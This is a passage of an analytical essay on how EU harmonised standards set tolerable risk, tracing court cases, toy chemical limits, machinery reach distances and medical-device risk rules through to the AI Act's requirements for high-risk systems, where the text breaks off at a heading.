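If the standard satisfies the requirements it is meant to cover, the Commission must publish its reference "without delay". CEN and CENELEC's *CEN-CENELEC follow-up to IMCO structured dialogue with EVP Séjourné*, a letter to a committee of the European Parliament, puts the average time from request to citation at 6.1 years, a figure from the Commission's evaluation of 2024 data. Citation accounted for 1.2 of those years, of which the Commission took 0.9, although it had cut its share to 0.7 by 2026. The Commission's reform proposal of October 2026 would reduce the overall average to four years, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026).

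An official who spots the problem with toddlers at this point can refuse to cite the standard, but that would leave heater manufacturers without a usable one after six years of work, and a new draft might take years more.

Member states can also raise a formal objection to a standard, a procedure that dates from the 1985 model directive. The European Parliament has been able to do so since 2012. The Commission consults a committee of national experts, then decides whether to publish, restrict or refuse the standard's reference, or to withdraw one already published. The committee's opinion is only advisory before the reference is published, but the stricter voting procedure applies afterwards, so national governments can prevent the Commission from withdrawing a standard it no longer trusts.

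Consumer associations, hospitals and competing manufacturers cannot file an objection themselves and must find a government or a parliamentary majority to act for them. They can follow objections on the European Commission's *Notification system* web page, where the Commission announces pending objections and publishes its decisions. To succeed, whoever files the objection must also argue that the standard falls short of the law. For example, a government could use burn data to show that toddlers get hurt at 60°C, but it would still have to persuade the Commission that "dangerous" means dangerous to toddlers.

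### The restricted citation of EN 18031

The Commission made this sort of judgement in January 2025, about the security of devices with radio connections, such as home cameras, smart toys and payment terminals. The Radio Equipment Directive contains three requirements for them, each about a line long. Equipment must not harm the network or misuse its resources, it must have safeguards for personal data and privacy, and it must support features that protect against fraud. CEN and CENELEC turned these requirements into a three-part standard, EN 18031, with one part for each.

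The European Commission's *Guidance on the application of the harmonised standards series EN 18031:2024* gives 1 August 2025 as the date from which the requirements apply. Manufacturers needed a cited standard before then. The European Commission (2025) cited all three parts of the series in its decision of 28 January 2025, but attached notices withholding the presumption of conformity from some of their content.

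One notice excludes the sections headed "rationale" and "guidance", so a manufacturer cannot rely on explanatory text as if it were a requirement. The standard regulated default and user-set passwords, but a manufacturer could apply its clauses in a way that let the user go without any password, so in another notice the Commission refused the presumption of conformity for devices designed that way. For toys and childcare equipment, it withheld the presumption where the standard's access controls did not ensure that a parent or guardian was in charge.

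The third part covers equipment that handles money. *Understanding EU Commission Implementation of Decision (EU) 2025/138*, a guide from the wireless module maker Ezurio, reproduces the notice on clause 6.3.2.4, which contains the criteria for assessing secure software updates. The clause offered several methods, such as digital signatures or access controls, but the Commission considered none of them sufficient on its own where financial assets were at stake.

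The password question shows how a technical clause can contain a political choice. A camera that works straight out of the box is convenient for the buyer and cheaper for the manufacturer to support, but some of the harm from weak security falls on strangers. In 2016 the Mirai malware took over hundreds of thousands of poorly protected devices, largely by trying factory passwords, and its operators used the devices to knock major websites offline. A committee that lets users skip the password has weighed one group's convenience against another's safety. The Commission reversed the committee's decision on this point.

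According to CAICT's *European Union*, a notice from a Chinese telecommunications research institute, a manufacturer that follows the cited standard can declare conformity itself. One that does not meet the restriction's constraints needs a type-examination certificate from a notified body, an independent testing organisation that a member state has approved. A firm can therefore still try to sell a camera without a compulsory password, but it must first obtain this certificate.

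The Commission could remove something from the standard but could not rewrite it. In its notice on updates, it rejected the committee's criteria without replacing them, so until the committee revises the clause, a notified body decides case by case what is secure enough for a payment device. Manufacturers pay notified bodies, which are often private companies. Where they are, the decision about residual risk has passed from one private body to another, and the Commission sets only the minimum.

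### Meroni and the limits of delegation

On 13 June 1958, in a case about scrap metal, the Court of Justice first ruled on how far public institutions may leave such decisions to private bodies.

The High Authority, the executive of the European Coal and Steel Community, set up a scheme to keep down the price of scrap for steelmakers. Firms that used scrap paid a levy, which subsidised expensive imports. Two Brussels organisations governed by Belgian private law ran the scheme and calculated what each firm owed. When the Italian steelmaker Meroni disputed its bill, the High Authority issued an enforceable demand based on the organisations' figures. Meroni asked the Court to annul the demand.

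The Court accepted that the High Authority could delegate clearly defined executive powers, but only if it supervised their use strictly and by objective criteria. The High Authority could not delegate a discretion wide enough to amount to making economic policy, because the delegate's choices would then replace its own and bring about an "actual transfer of responsibility". The organisations also had to meet the duties that would have bound the High Authority itself, such as giving reasons and submitting to review by the Court. The High Authority had adopted their figures unchanged, so nobody with public responsibility had made the decision.

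Lawyers still call this the Meroni doctrine. The Court applied it less strictly in 2014, when it upheld the power of the EU's securities regulator to ban short selling in an emergency. The legislation in that case set out detailed conditions for using the power, and the regulator was a public agency. Critics of the New Approach point out that a standards committee is a private body and that an essential requirement may place hardly any conditions on its work.

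### Fra.bo and the power of a private certifier

On 12 July 2012 the Court ruled in a case about a private body whose technical rules had shut a manufacturer out of a market. Fra.bo, an Italian firm, made copper fittings for joining water and gas pipes. In Germany, the DVGW, a private association for the gas and water industry, wrote the relevant technical standard and certified products against it. It certified Fra.bo's fitting in 2000 for five years. It later added a 3,000-hour test, meant to ensure that fittings lasted longer, and in 2005 it cancelled the certificate because Fra.bo had not supplied a positive result from the test.

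No harmonised standard existed for these fittings. German regulations treated DVGW-certified products as complying with the law, and hardly anyone bought fittings without the certification. The DVGW argued that the treaty rules on the free movement of goods did not bind it because they bound states. The Court held that those rules apply to a private body's standardisation and certification work where national law treats the products it certifies as compliant and this restricts sales of products it has not certified.

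The ruling meant that a private association whose product rules had such effects could no longer avoid the treaty by pointing to its private status. It would have to justify the 3,000-hour test much as a government would. A manufacturer can therefore invoke free movement to challenge a standard that is too strict, but a householder whose pipes burst because a standard is too lax cannot, because the lax standard does not restrict trade.

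### James Elliott and the standard as EU law

The Court addressed harmonised standards themselves in a dispute about a cracked building. James Elliott Construction had built a youth centre in Dublin on crushed stone supplied by Irish Asphalt. The stone contained pyrite, a mineral that swells when it reacts with air and water, and the floors and ceilings cracked. The builder spent more than €1 million on repairs and sued the supplier. The contract called for stone that met the Irish version of a harmonised standard, EN 13242, so the Irish Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice how to interpret the standard, and whether it had jurisdiction to interpret a text written by a private body at all.

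The Court of Justice ruled on 27 October 2016 that it had jurisdiction to interpret a harmonised standard. It held that a standard whose reference the Commission has published forms part of EU law, because it implements a directive and has legal effects through the presumption of conformity. A private organisation had drafted the standard, but the directive's essential requirements "strictly governed" it, and the Commission had initiated, managed and monitored the work.

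The ruling did not settle the whole dispute between the parties. The Court added that the standard did not bind the Irish judges in how they established a breach of a private contract. The presumption that a product is fit for its intended use also did not determine whether the supplier had delivered stone of adequate quality under Irish sales law.

As a result, national courts could ask the Court of Justice what a clause in a standard means, and in 2017 the Court interpreted the scope of a standard for structural steel in Anstar, a Finnish case. The Commission also changed its practice, and from the end of 2018 it published references to standards through formal implementing decisions instead of simple notices. Such a decision has an official author and a stated legal basis, which makes it easier to identify who is responsible. It remained unsettled whether the Court could strike down the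 content of a standard, for instance because the standard allows too much risk.

### Public.Resource.Org and access to the text

In 2018 two non-profit organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. They reasoned that if harmonised standards are law, people should be able to read them without paying. The Commission refused, citing the standards bodies' copyright and commercial interests, and in 2021 the General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts, upheld the refusal.

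The Court of Justice overturned both decisions on 5 March 2024. It found an overriding public interest in disclosing the standards because their legal effects make them part of EU law (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The European harmonised technical standards on the safety of toys*, 2024). Citizens must be able to find out what the law requires and check whether a product complies. The judges acknowledged that harmonised standards are voluntary, but gave more weight to what manufacturers gain by following them. Manufacturers that do not follow them must prove compliance by other, often costly, means (Johansen, *When the technical meets the political*).

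The Court decided the case without ruling on copyright, and each side interpreted that in its own favour. CEN and CENELEC's *Copyright protection of Harmonized Standards not in question* (2024) welcomed the Court's decision not to follow its Advocate General, who had proposed to deny harmonised standards copyright protection. Euronews (2024) reported that the applicants' lawyers predicted a "full reset" of the system. The lawyers were thinking mainly of money. Standards bodies finance their work by selling their documents, and IBF Solutions, a machine-safety consultancy, warned that free access could deprive technical committees of funds and suggested that the Commission might have to fill the gap.

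An outsider can now read the heater standard for free and find the 60°C limit in its annex. This makes it more likely that someone will notice a political decision, but usually only after the committee has made it and the Commission has cited the standard.

The judgment also led to a dispute with ISO and IEC, the two main international standards organisations, because many European standards reproduce their texts. In 2024 the Commission released some of these standards in response to access requests, and on 6 December ISO and IEC sued it in the General Court. *Case T-631/24* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025) lists their arguments. They say the Commission should have consulted them first, never assessed whether a public interest justified releasing international standards as distinct from harmonised ones, and ignored possible damage to international relations. The General Court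 does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026. If ISO and IEC win on the first argument, the Commission can probably consult them and decide again. The second argument matters more, because if it succeeds, the international text could stay behind a paywall even when a European standard consists of little else.

A Dutch case about cigarettes shows that readers can do little with free access to a standard alone. EU tobacco law caps the tar, nicotine and carbon monoxide that a cigarette may emit and prescribes ISO methods for measuring them. A foundation that campaigns against youth smoking objected that these methods ignore how people smoke, since fingers and lips block part of the filter. *So the tobacco industry can just keep on cheating?*, from the anti-smoking campaign site TabakNee, puts average emissions in actual use at two to three times the measured figures, so a cigarette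 that passes the test could still exceed the legal limit when smoked.

On 21 April 2026 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the foundation must have free access to the ISO methods, at the EU's expense. According to the Court's *Harmful substances emitted by filter cigarettes* (2026), the foundation could not insist on a different method, because it had been able to read the official one. A Dutch appeal court applied this in October and ruled that the food safety authority need not use the stricter measurement, according to Nieuws.nl's *College wijst strengere meetmethode sjoemelsigaretten af* (2026). The tobacco case differs from that of a harmonised standard because the legislators made the ISO method compulsory. They wrote the limits into the law in milligrams, but the test method still determined how much protection smokers received.

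### Whether private bodies make law

The 2016 judgment in James Elliott strengthened the legal basis for Röhling's 1972 complaint that standards bodies would decide how much danger the public faced. Only the EU's institutions can make EU law, yet a private committee writes harmonised standards, which are part of that law once cited. Under Meroni, a public authority may not give an outside body wide discretion over policy. The committee seems to have that kind of discretion if an essential requirement does not specify how much risk may remain. Now that the Court treats harmonised standards as law, it is hard to maintain the earlier defence that they were merely useful private documents and that no law-making power had been transferred.

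Defenders have two other answers. The first is that standards are voluntary, since Article 2 of the Regulation defines a standard as a specification "with which compliance is not compulsory". Meroni, by contrast, had to pay the levy.

This accurately describes the manufacturer's position, although doing without the standard can be expensive. It is much less accurate for everyone else. The manufacturer, not the family that buys the heater, chooses whether to build it to the standard, and an inspector who finds the surface at 60°C must presume that it is safe enough.

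The second answer, that public authorities supervise the process, is stronger. The Commission requests the standard, specifies its content, checks the result and gives it legal effect by citing it. Governments vote on the request, and both they and Parliament can object to the outcome. On this account, the committee only prepares a text and the Commission makes the law. The Advocate General in James Elliott called the system a "controlled" delegation of legislative power, and the Court relied on the Commission's supervision when it accepted the standard as part of EU law. The Court has so far not found that harmonised standards breach the Meroni doctrine. EN 18031 shows that this supervision can change a standard, even late in the process and against the committee's view.

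But the supervisor needs something to judge the text by. The Court's statement that the essential requirements strictly govern a standard fits the detailed 1987 directive on pressure vessels much better than it fits a single line about protection from fraud. The Commission used its own judgement when it decided that one safeguard was too few for updates to payment devices, because the directive did not answer that question. That judgement is easier to challenge than a committee's, because the Commission publishes a decision and answers to Parliament. Still, the 1985 Resolution had reserved the essential safety requirements for the legislators, who had not settled this point.

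Closer Commission supervision makes the arrangement easier to defend under Meroni but makes it harder to treat the standards bodies' work as a private product for sale. *Is It Really All about the Money?*, an academic analysis of the 2024 judgment, observes that the Court and its Advocate General placed the Commission at the centre of European standardisation. Closer checking may also lengthen a procedure that already takes six years. In *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, written for an open-source technology association, Adach (2026) lists uncertainty about the legal status of harmonised standards among the reasons for the current reform.

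Whether the delegation is lawful therefore probably depends on the individual product law. If the law sets a target such as "no burn to a child's hand after four seconds of contact", the committee has an engineering problem, and the Commission can check its solution. If the law mentions only dangerous temperatures, the committee also has to decide whom to protect and for how long a contact.

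## Who set the tolerable risk for machines, toys and medical devices

EU product laws differ in how much of the decision about risk they leave open. For machines, standards committees decide how far a guard must stand from a moving part, which affects how many people can still reach that part. For toys, legislators have written limits on toxic chemicals into the law. Makers of medical devices mostly judge for themselves how much risk is acceptable, although others check their reasoning and the Commission has tried to limit their discretion.

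### Machines: safety distances in EN ISO 13857

A fence around a saw protects people only if they can't reach over it to the blade. The Machinery Directive of 2006 requires guards to stand at an adequate distance from the danger zone but gives no figures. Designers find the distances in EN ISO 13857, the European edition of an international standard.

The simplest figure in ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2019), the international text, concerns hazards overhead, such as an exposed drive belt. The belt must run at least 2,700 mm above the level where people stand, or 2,500 mm if any injury would be both minor and unlikely. For fences, the required distance depends on the height of the fence and the height of the hazard. ISO provides one table for hazards that are unlikely to injure anyone and would do only minor harm. A stricter table, which the guard manufacturer Troax reproduces in a brochure,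 covers all other hazards. For a hazard 1,000 mm above the floor, the two tables give these horizontal distances:

| Height of fence | Injury minor and unlikely | All other hazards |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 mm | 1,400 mm | 1,500 mm |
| 1,200 mm | 1,000 mm | 1,400 mm |
| 1,400 mm | 900 mm | 1,000 mm |
| 1,600 mm | 300 mm | 800 mm |
| 1,800 mm | 0 mm | 0 mm |

The distances depend on how far people can reach. ISO considered it impractical to protect everyone, so it based its values on the 95th percentile, the size that 95 per cent of people do not exceed. It acknowledges that some people "of extreme dimensions" will still be able to reach the hazard. Taken literally, this means that a factory with 400 workers would have about twenty whose reach the committee did not plan for, though few of them would ever try to reach over the fence. Planning for the 99th percentile would reduce that number to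 about four, but the fences would take up more floor space. As with the safety margin of an air tank, measurement can't determine whether the extra safety is worth the space. The directive's state-of-the-art principle doesn't determine it either, because any manufacturer is technically able to place a fence further away.

ISO also chose whom the distances should protect. They apply to people aged 14 and over, except that the distances for reaching through openings also cover children from the age of three. ISO assumed that nobody would climb, jump, stand on a chair or use a tool to reach further, so the distances do not cover a worker who stands on a crate to free a jammed part.

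Designers may use the table with the shorter distances only if an injury would be both minor and unlikely. ISO counts an injury as minor if it does no permanent damage, and gives bruises and broken fingernails as examples. It counts an injury as unlikely if, for instance, the part moves slowly enough for a person to get away. The committee thus also accepted that a few more people would be bruised in return for more compact machines, but not that more people would lose fingers. A version of the standard listed by the document seller Accuris heads the tables "Low risk" and "High risk".

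The manufacturer still decides which table applies. If it classes the hazard as minor and unlikely, a 1,600 mm fence can stand half a metre closer to the hazard. Committees that write standards for a single type of machine can also change the distances, and their figures then take precedence.

Practical experience also influenced the figures. BSI's *Safety of machinery*, the British standards body's description of an earlier European standard on reach by the legs, attributes the values to "practical experience which has been found to be adequate". Finding it adequate was a judgement about risk, made by people on standards committees. ISO (1996), a predecessor of today's standard written to support the Machinery Directive, described machinery as safe if people could probably operate and maintain it without injury, but set no threshold for that probability.

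### Toys: chemical limits in the law

Legislators have long set numerical limits themselves for substances such as lead in toy paint. Lead does its damage slowly, and no doctor can trace a child's learning difficulties to one toy, whereas the cause is obvious when someone is hurt because a fence stands too close to a saw.

The first Toy Safety Directive, of 1988, limited how much of certain elements a child could take up from toys each day, for example 0.7 micrograms of lead or 0.1 micrograms of arsenic. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 1 March 2012* (2012) explains that toys were allowed to contribute no more than 10 per cent of a small child's intake, which was assumed to be at most half of what adults were estimated to take in with their food.

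A laboratory cannot test a toy against a child's daily uptake, so the standard EN 71-3 converted these amounts into limits per kilogram of toy material, assuming that a child swallows 8 mg of material a day. Its drafters then lowered the limit for barium to reduce children's exposure and raised those for arsenic and antimony so that laboratories could measure them. A committee could therefore still change the level of protection slightly, even though the law fixed the daily amounts.

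For the second directive, in 2009, the legislators replaced this method with one based on toxicology. It starts from the tolerable daily intake, the amount per kilogram of body weight that scientists consider a person can take in every day without harm. Because children also absorb these substances from food and other sources, toys may use up only a share of it. The limit follows from a simple formula:

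limit = (share for toys × tolerable daily intake × child's weight) ÷ toy material swallowed per day

For arsenic, the tolerable daily intake was 1 microgram per kilogram of body weight, and the legislators allotted 5 per cent of it to toys. A child weighing 7.5 kg may therefore take in 0.375 micrograms a day from toys. If the child swallows 8 mg of scraped-off paint a day, the paint may release up to 47 mg of arsenic per kilogram. Children swallow more of other materials, an estimated 100 mg a day of brittle ones such as chalk and 400 mg of liquid or sticky ones, so their limits are lower, at 3.8 and 0.9 mg/kg.

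Most of the inputs are scientific estimates, but the share allotted to toys is a policy choice. The EU's scientific committee recommended a maximum of 10 per cent. For especially toxic elements, including arsenic, lead and mercury, legislators halved this to 5 per cent so that toys would contain only the traces that remain despite good manufacturing practice. At 10 per cent, the arsenic limit for scraped-off paint would have been about 94 mg/kg.

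### Germany's challenge to the toy limits

Germany voted against the 2009 directive because it believed its existing limits protected children better, Courthouse News reported. Those limits came from the 1988 directive, which Germany had put into national law. EU law lets a member state keep stricter rules for health reasons if the Commission approves. In January 2011, Germany applied to keep its limits for lead, barium, arsenic, antimony and mercury. Sweden supported the application, while Poland opposed it as a barrier to trade. The Czech Republic also wanted stricter protection, but for the whole EU.

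On arsenic, Germany relied on the European Food Safety Authority, which had concluded in 2009 that the old tolerable intake was no longer appropriate and that the evidence was too uncertain to set a new one. Germany also objected that the directive allowed more arsenic in scraped-off paint than EN 71-3 had. The European Commission consulted another scientific committee, which considered an intake of about 1 microgram per kilogram a day a "pragmatic" limit because it did not increase the incidence of tumours. The directive was already based on that value. The Commission added that Germany's own limits came from the 1985 food estimates, not the new research.

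The disagreement over antimony was purely about how much exposure to accept, so more toxicology would not have settled it. The Commission thought a limit was strict enough if it kept children below the harmful dose. Germany conceded that the directive's limit would not harm anyone's health, but saw no need to raise the limit and allow exposure that manufacturers could avoid.

In March 2012 the Commission rejected the German limits for arsenic, antimony and mercury and allowed those for lead and barium until July 2013 at the latest. Germany sued. In 2014 the General Court annulled the decision on lead because the Commission's reasoning was contradictory, and did not rule on barium because the Commission had meanwhile changed the EU limit. It upheld the decision on the other three elements, and the Court of Justice dismissed Germany's appeal on 9 July 2015. The Court of Justice of the European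 Union's *The Court, in line with the General Court, confirms the Commission's ban* (2015) states that a member state may assess a risk differently from the EU legislature without new scientific evidence, but must show that its own rules protect health better.

That was hard to show because the two systems measured different things. If a child is assumed to swallow 8 mg of toy material a day, Germany's daily limit for arsenic converts to 12.5 mg per kilogram for every type of material. This is much stricter than the directive's limit for scraped-off paint but much laxer than its limits for chalk or slime. A country can therefore legitimately prefer less risk and still lose because it cannot prove that its rules reduce the risk.

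Germany achieved more through later legislation than in court. The EU has lowered its limit for lead in scraped-off paint from 160 to 23 mg/kg and its limit for barium from 56,000 to 18,750 mg/kg. Germany also had stricter limits on nitrosamines, a group of substances that includes carcinogens, in rubber toys that small children put in their mouths. The EU's newest toy law contains the same limits. The EU limits for arsenic, antimony and mercury, on which Germany lost in court, have not changed.

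### The Toy Safety Regulation of 2025

That law is the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2025/2509* (2025), adopted on 26 November 2025. It replaces the 2009 directive from 1 August 2030, according to *EU Toy Safety Regulation 2025/2509 Published* (2025), a notice from the testing company Bureau Veritas.

Under the new law, legislators decide even more of the chemical risk. They banned classes of substances from toys, including those that cause cancer, damage fertility, disrupt hormones or trigger asthma. When the EU classifies a substance in one of these groups under its chemicals legislation, the ban applies without a separate decision on toys. Legislators also banned the intentional use of PFAS, a large family of very persistent chemicals. Traces that manufacturers cannot avoid remain legal if the toy is still safe. Anyone who wants an exemption must convince the European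 Chemicals Agency, a public body, that the substance is safe in toys and has no suitable alternative. Even then, an exemption is impossible if the EU bans the substance from consumer goods in general.

The legislators kept numerical limits for some elements. According to the preamble, the limits for arsenic, cadmium, lead, mercury and two other highly toxic substances should be half the level scientists consider safe.

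Limits fixed in law had again proved hard to update. In its 2023 proposal for the new law, the European Commission complained that it could not adapt the limits for toys intended for children over three. It can now revise limits for all toys through delegated acts, which Parliament or the Council can block. In a declaration attached to Parliament's vote, the Commission described its regular reviews of hazardous chemicals in toys as a basis for such changes (European Parliament, 2025).

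Under the old directive, some new toys met all the specific requirements but still endangered children. The European Parliament and Council therefore also required that authorities be able to act against any dangerous toy, even one that meets the specific requirements.

### Medical devices: acceptability under ISO 14971

ISO 14971 is the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices. A manufacturer lists the hazards, estimates how likely and how severe each harm would be, and compares the result with criteria it has written into a risk management plan. If a risk is too high, the manufacturer can change the design, add protection such as an alarm, or give users safety information. It then compares the remaining risk with the same criteria.

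The standard contains no limit for acceptable risk because no single figure could suit every device. Patients with failing hearts, for example, accept a risk from an artificial valve that nobody would accept from a thermometer. In an annex to the 2007 edition, ISO explained that the decision about what risk is acceptable "is left to the manufacturer".

The main European directive on medical devices, from 1993, instead required manufacturers to reduce risks "as far as possible" and to weigh the remaining risks against the benefit to patients. In November 2010 the Commission formally objected to several harmonised standards, including the European edition of ISO 14971, and had their coverage of the medical device directives examined in depth.

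The result was a new European edition, CEN's *Medical devices* (2012). CEN left ISO's text as it was and rewrote the annexes that map it to the directives. These now listed seven "content deviations", points where a manufacturer who followed the standard might still fall short of the law. The two most important concerned who decides and what counts:

- The standard seemed to let manufacturers choose the threshold of acceptable risk and then ignore every risk below it. Under the directive, they had to reduce all risks as far as possible before applying any such threshold.
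- The standard mentioned reducing risks to a level "as low as reasonably practicable", which includes an element of cost. According to the annex, the directive left no room for economic considerations.

Under the other points, manufacturers could not discard negligible risks, and they had to weigh risks against benefits in every case, not only when a risk exceeded their own criteria. Even if a safe design had already made a risk acceptable, they had to add alarms or other protection that would reduce it further. They could not claim that a warning in the instructions made the device safer, and they had to follow the directive's more precise wording on safe design and construction.

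Suppose the maker of an infusion pump decides that one serious overdose per million infusions is acceptable, and its pump meets that limit. A second flow sensor would halve the number of overdoses but add €40 to the price. The standard allowed the manufacturer to leave the sensor out, but the 2012 annexes required it because it made the pump safer, regardless of the price.

### The dispute over cost

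Notified bodies and industry replied in the Notified Bodies Recommendation Group's *Consensus Paper for the Interpretation and Application of Annexes Z* (2014). Twelve of the working group's eighteen members came from manufacturers or their associations, and six from notified bodies. According to the paper's cover, the Commission had not accepted it.

The group argued that nobody could say where to stop reducing risk if "as far as possible" had no limit, and that devices might become too expensive for many patients. It also pointed to the preamble of the 1993 directive, which said that any duty to reduce risk should be interpreted in the light of "technical and economical considerations compatible with a high level of protection". This was a strong argument, since the preamble dealt with the point in dispute. The Commission had also accepted reasonable cost as a limit in its guide to the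 Machinery Directive.

The group's own solution was weaker. It recommended that manufacturers treat a risk as acceptable if death or a serious decline in health was "unlikely", but did not say how unlikely. Otherwise, the group said, they should reduce the risk to an end-point, preferably one taken from a harmonised standard for that type of device. If no recognised standard or publication existed, they could use their own criteria, based on past data, medical practice and the state of the art. The group also said that manufacturers should not trade safety for profit and should document their reasoning. These recommendations would have given manufacturers back much of the discretion that the annexes had taken away.

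Legislators took up the dispute in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), which replaced the directives on medical devices other than laboratory tests. Its first annex defines reducing risks as far as possible as reducing them "without adversely affecting the benefit-risk ratio". A manufacturer need not thicken the casing of a pacemaker if the extra bulk would make the operation more dangerous than the fault the thicker casing prevents. The definition does not include cost, so read literally it would still require the €40 sensor, which does not make the balance of benefit and risk any worse. A manufacturer could reply that patients do not benefit from a pump their hospital cannot afford, but it is unclear from the text whether that counts.

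The Regulation also requires a risk management system very similar to the process in ISO 14971. Manufacturers must manage risks so that the residual risk "is judged acceptable", a phrase later repeated almost unchanged in the AI Act. The Regulation does not specify who decides this, but since the duty falls on the manufacturer, the manufacturer judges first, and a notified body reviews that judgement for riskier devices. The Regulation also covers some products with no medical purpose, such as coloured contact lenses, which offer no benefit to patients to weigh against the risk. For these, the European Parliament and Council allowed no more than the "maximum acceptable risk" consistent with a high level of protection, and again set no figure.

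CEN then adapted the European edition of the standard to the new law. In its request for medical device standards, the European Commission (2021) had asked for a clear indication of which legal requirements each specification was meant to cover. An amendment of December 2021 supplied new annexes and left the technical content identical to ISO's, according to BSI's *European standard for risk management of medical devices is amended*. *Amendment to the European Standard for Risk Management of Medical Devices*, by the consultancy Critical Catalyst, notes that the annexes list no deviations. In May 2022 the European Commission (2022) cited the standard for in vitro diagnostic devices, such as blood tests.

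The list of deviations disappeared largely because the law had changed. The Commission had won stricter duties to document risks and weigh them against benefits. However, in the current edition, CEN still requires manufacturers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk and lets them choose the level.

### The Copenhagen workshop of 2001

At a workshop in Copenhagen on 29 and 30 November 2001, officials, standards bodies, companies and campaigners had already argued about which of these decisions standards should settle. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency and the Danish trade ministry organised the workshop because they doubted that the New Approach suited environmental protection and long-term health. Goldenman, Hart and Levia reported the discussion for the agency in *The New Approach in Setting Product Standards* (2002). One cause of concern was a law on packaging waste. CEN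 had written five standards for it, and the Commission had fully approved only the one on composting.

Evangelos Vardakas, a director in the Commission's enterprise department, called the New Approach a success, particularly for safety. He supported this by comparing electrical accidents in Germany with those in the United States, where the voltage is half as high. The comparison favoured Germany, but it is weak evidence for the New Approach because the two countries also differ in their wiring and installation rules, and Germany had electrical safety standards long before 1985. Vardakas added the condition that legislators must not hand "political" matters to the standards bodies.

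The background paper from the Danish Environmental Protection Agency contained better evidence for the supporters. Disputes over the environment and long-term health had mainly affected toys and packaging, two of the 26 product areas under the New Approach. These two areas accounted for only 26 of more than 3,500 standards. But the small number of disputes does not necessarily mean there was little harm. The same paper explained that the effects of low exposure are difficult to link to any one product, and people rarely complain about an injury they cannot trace.

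Industry also wanted a clearer division. Aage Hillersborg of LEGO, who chaired CEN's committee on toys, said that manufacturers relied on harmonised standards for almost all the thousands of new toys sold each year. But he wanted politicians to give clear directions on the environment first, so that the committees' work could remain technical. David Perchard, CEN's consultant on packaging, thought the packaging law was vague because its drafters had disguised a lack of political direction. He believed some governments then tried to use the standards to get stricter rules than they had managed to pass as law.

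Critics doubted that committees could do this work even with better instructions. John Hontelez of the European Environmental Bureau, a federation of environmental groups, made the familiar objections that standards were voluntary only in theory and depended on industry. Franz Fiala of ANEC, which represents consumers in standardisation, complained that committees had discussed the noise of toy cap pistols for more than ten years without progress. He also said that the emission standards for heating appliances were so lenient that every existing model passed. Supporters answered that one unresolved case among so many toys showed how few problems there were. That does not address Fiala's complaint about heating appliances, since a standard that every existing model passes does not reduce emissions.

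Helge Andreasen, deputy head of the Danish agency, argued that the New Approach worked for safety partly because manufacturers had their own strong interest in preventing accidents. He said they had much less interest in removing a chemical whose effects might appear decades later, and that politicians, not technical committees, should decide how cautious to be about such effects.

The discussion groups largely agreed. They favoured standards where legislators could write clear essential requirements for similar products and where the environmental aims matched the producer's interests. They preferred ordinary legislation for political issues, uncertain long-term effects, and bans or limits on hazardous chemicals (Danish Environmental Protection Agency). The final report recorded general agreement that private standards bodies should not make significant political decisions where the risk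 was high or restrictions could be very costly for some groups (Danish Environmental Protection Agency). Danish ministers had also written to the Commission recommending that the toy directive itself list permitted or prohibited substances, and legislators took steps towards this in 2009 and 2025.

### Accident data, measurable exposure and recall

The participants based their distinction on the type of decision. The later history of machines, toys and medical devices suggests that it also matters how people find out a decision was wrong.

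For machines, accidents provide much of that information. When somebody reaches over a fence and loses a finger, the employer, the insurer and the safety inspector all learn of it, and they can measure the fence. If such accidents kept happening at the distances in the standard, the committee would have evidence that the distances should be larger. Each accident usually injures one person, so a committee can correct a mistake before it harms very many people. That makes leaving the choice of the 95th percentile to a committee easier to defend, although a public authority could have made the same choice and been more clearly accountable.

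Accident records are almost useless for chemicals in toys, but exposure can be measured. A laboratory can measure how much lead a paint releases, and toxicologists can estimate a tolerable intake from studies of people and animals. Legislators could therefore set the acceptable risk as a percentage of that intake and convert it into a limit that an inspector can check without asking a standards committee what is safe. The limit is only as reliable as the toxicology behind it. When scientists could not agree on a tolerable intake for arsenic, the Commission had to rely on a value that its own advisers called pragmatic.

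Neither method would work for medical devices as a whole, because the acceptable risk depends on the illness and the alternatives. Manufacturers usually know most about both, but they have a financial interest in which risks are judged acceptable. The 2017 Regulation therefore requires them to keep revising their risk estimates as they gain experience with the device, and to change their protective measures if necessary. Clinical data and notified bodies provide an outside check, which is weakest for a new device with few patients and no close equivalent.

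All three arrangements also depend on people being able to stop using a product once they know it is dangerous. An employer can switch off a machine and move its safety fence. Hospitals can return a faulty pump, but removing a faulty implant means another operation. Authorities can withdraw toys from sale and recall those already sold, and the EU has cut its lead limit to about a seventh of the 2009 figure, but neither measure removes the lead that children have already absorbed.

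## AI Act standards for high-risk systems

The Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 took its method from the New Approach and its wording on residual risk, almost unchanged, from the medical device rules. Legislators wrote essential requirements for what the Act calls high-risk AI systems, such as software that sorts job applications or scores borrowers. CEN and CENELEC are writing the technical detail for providers, the companies that develop such systems and sell them under their own names.

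An AI system can be high-risk because of how it is used or because it falls under existing product law. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, including education, recruitment, credit scoring, law enforcement and border control. Annex I lists product laws, such as those on toys, lifts and medical devices. AI is high-risk under these laws if it is the product or a safety component of it, and the product needs an independent assessment before sale. Most providers may assess their own systems as long as they keep extensive documentation, according to *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026), a legal and technical study of the Act's accuracy rule.

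The requirements are in Articles 9 to 15, and several of them depend on an adjective that somebody has to interpret:

| Article | Subject | What the provider must achieve |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Risk management | Residual risk that "is judged to be acceptable" |
| 10 | Data | Training and test data that are relevant and "sufficiently representative" |
| 11 | Documentation | A technical file showing that the system complies |
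| 12 | Record-keeping | Automatic logs that make the system's operation traceable |
| 13 | Information for users | Operation that is "sufficiently transparent" |
| 14 | Human oversight | Oversight measures "commensurate with the risks" |
| 15 | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | An "appropriate level" of each |

Article 8 requires providers to meet all of these requirements in light of the "generally acknowledged state of the art". The words "generally acknowledged" bring the duty close to the least strict of the three Kalkar formulas, under which an authority asks what most practitioners accept. AI methods change within months, so common practice can be far behind what the best developers can do.

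### Residual risk under Article 9

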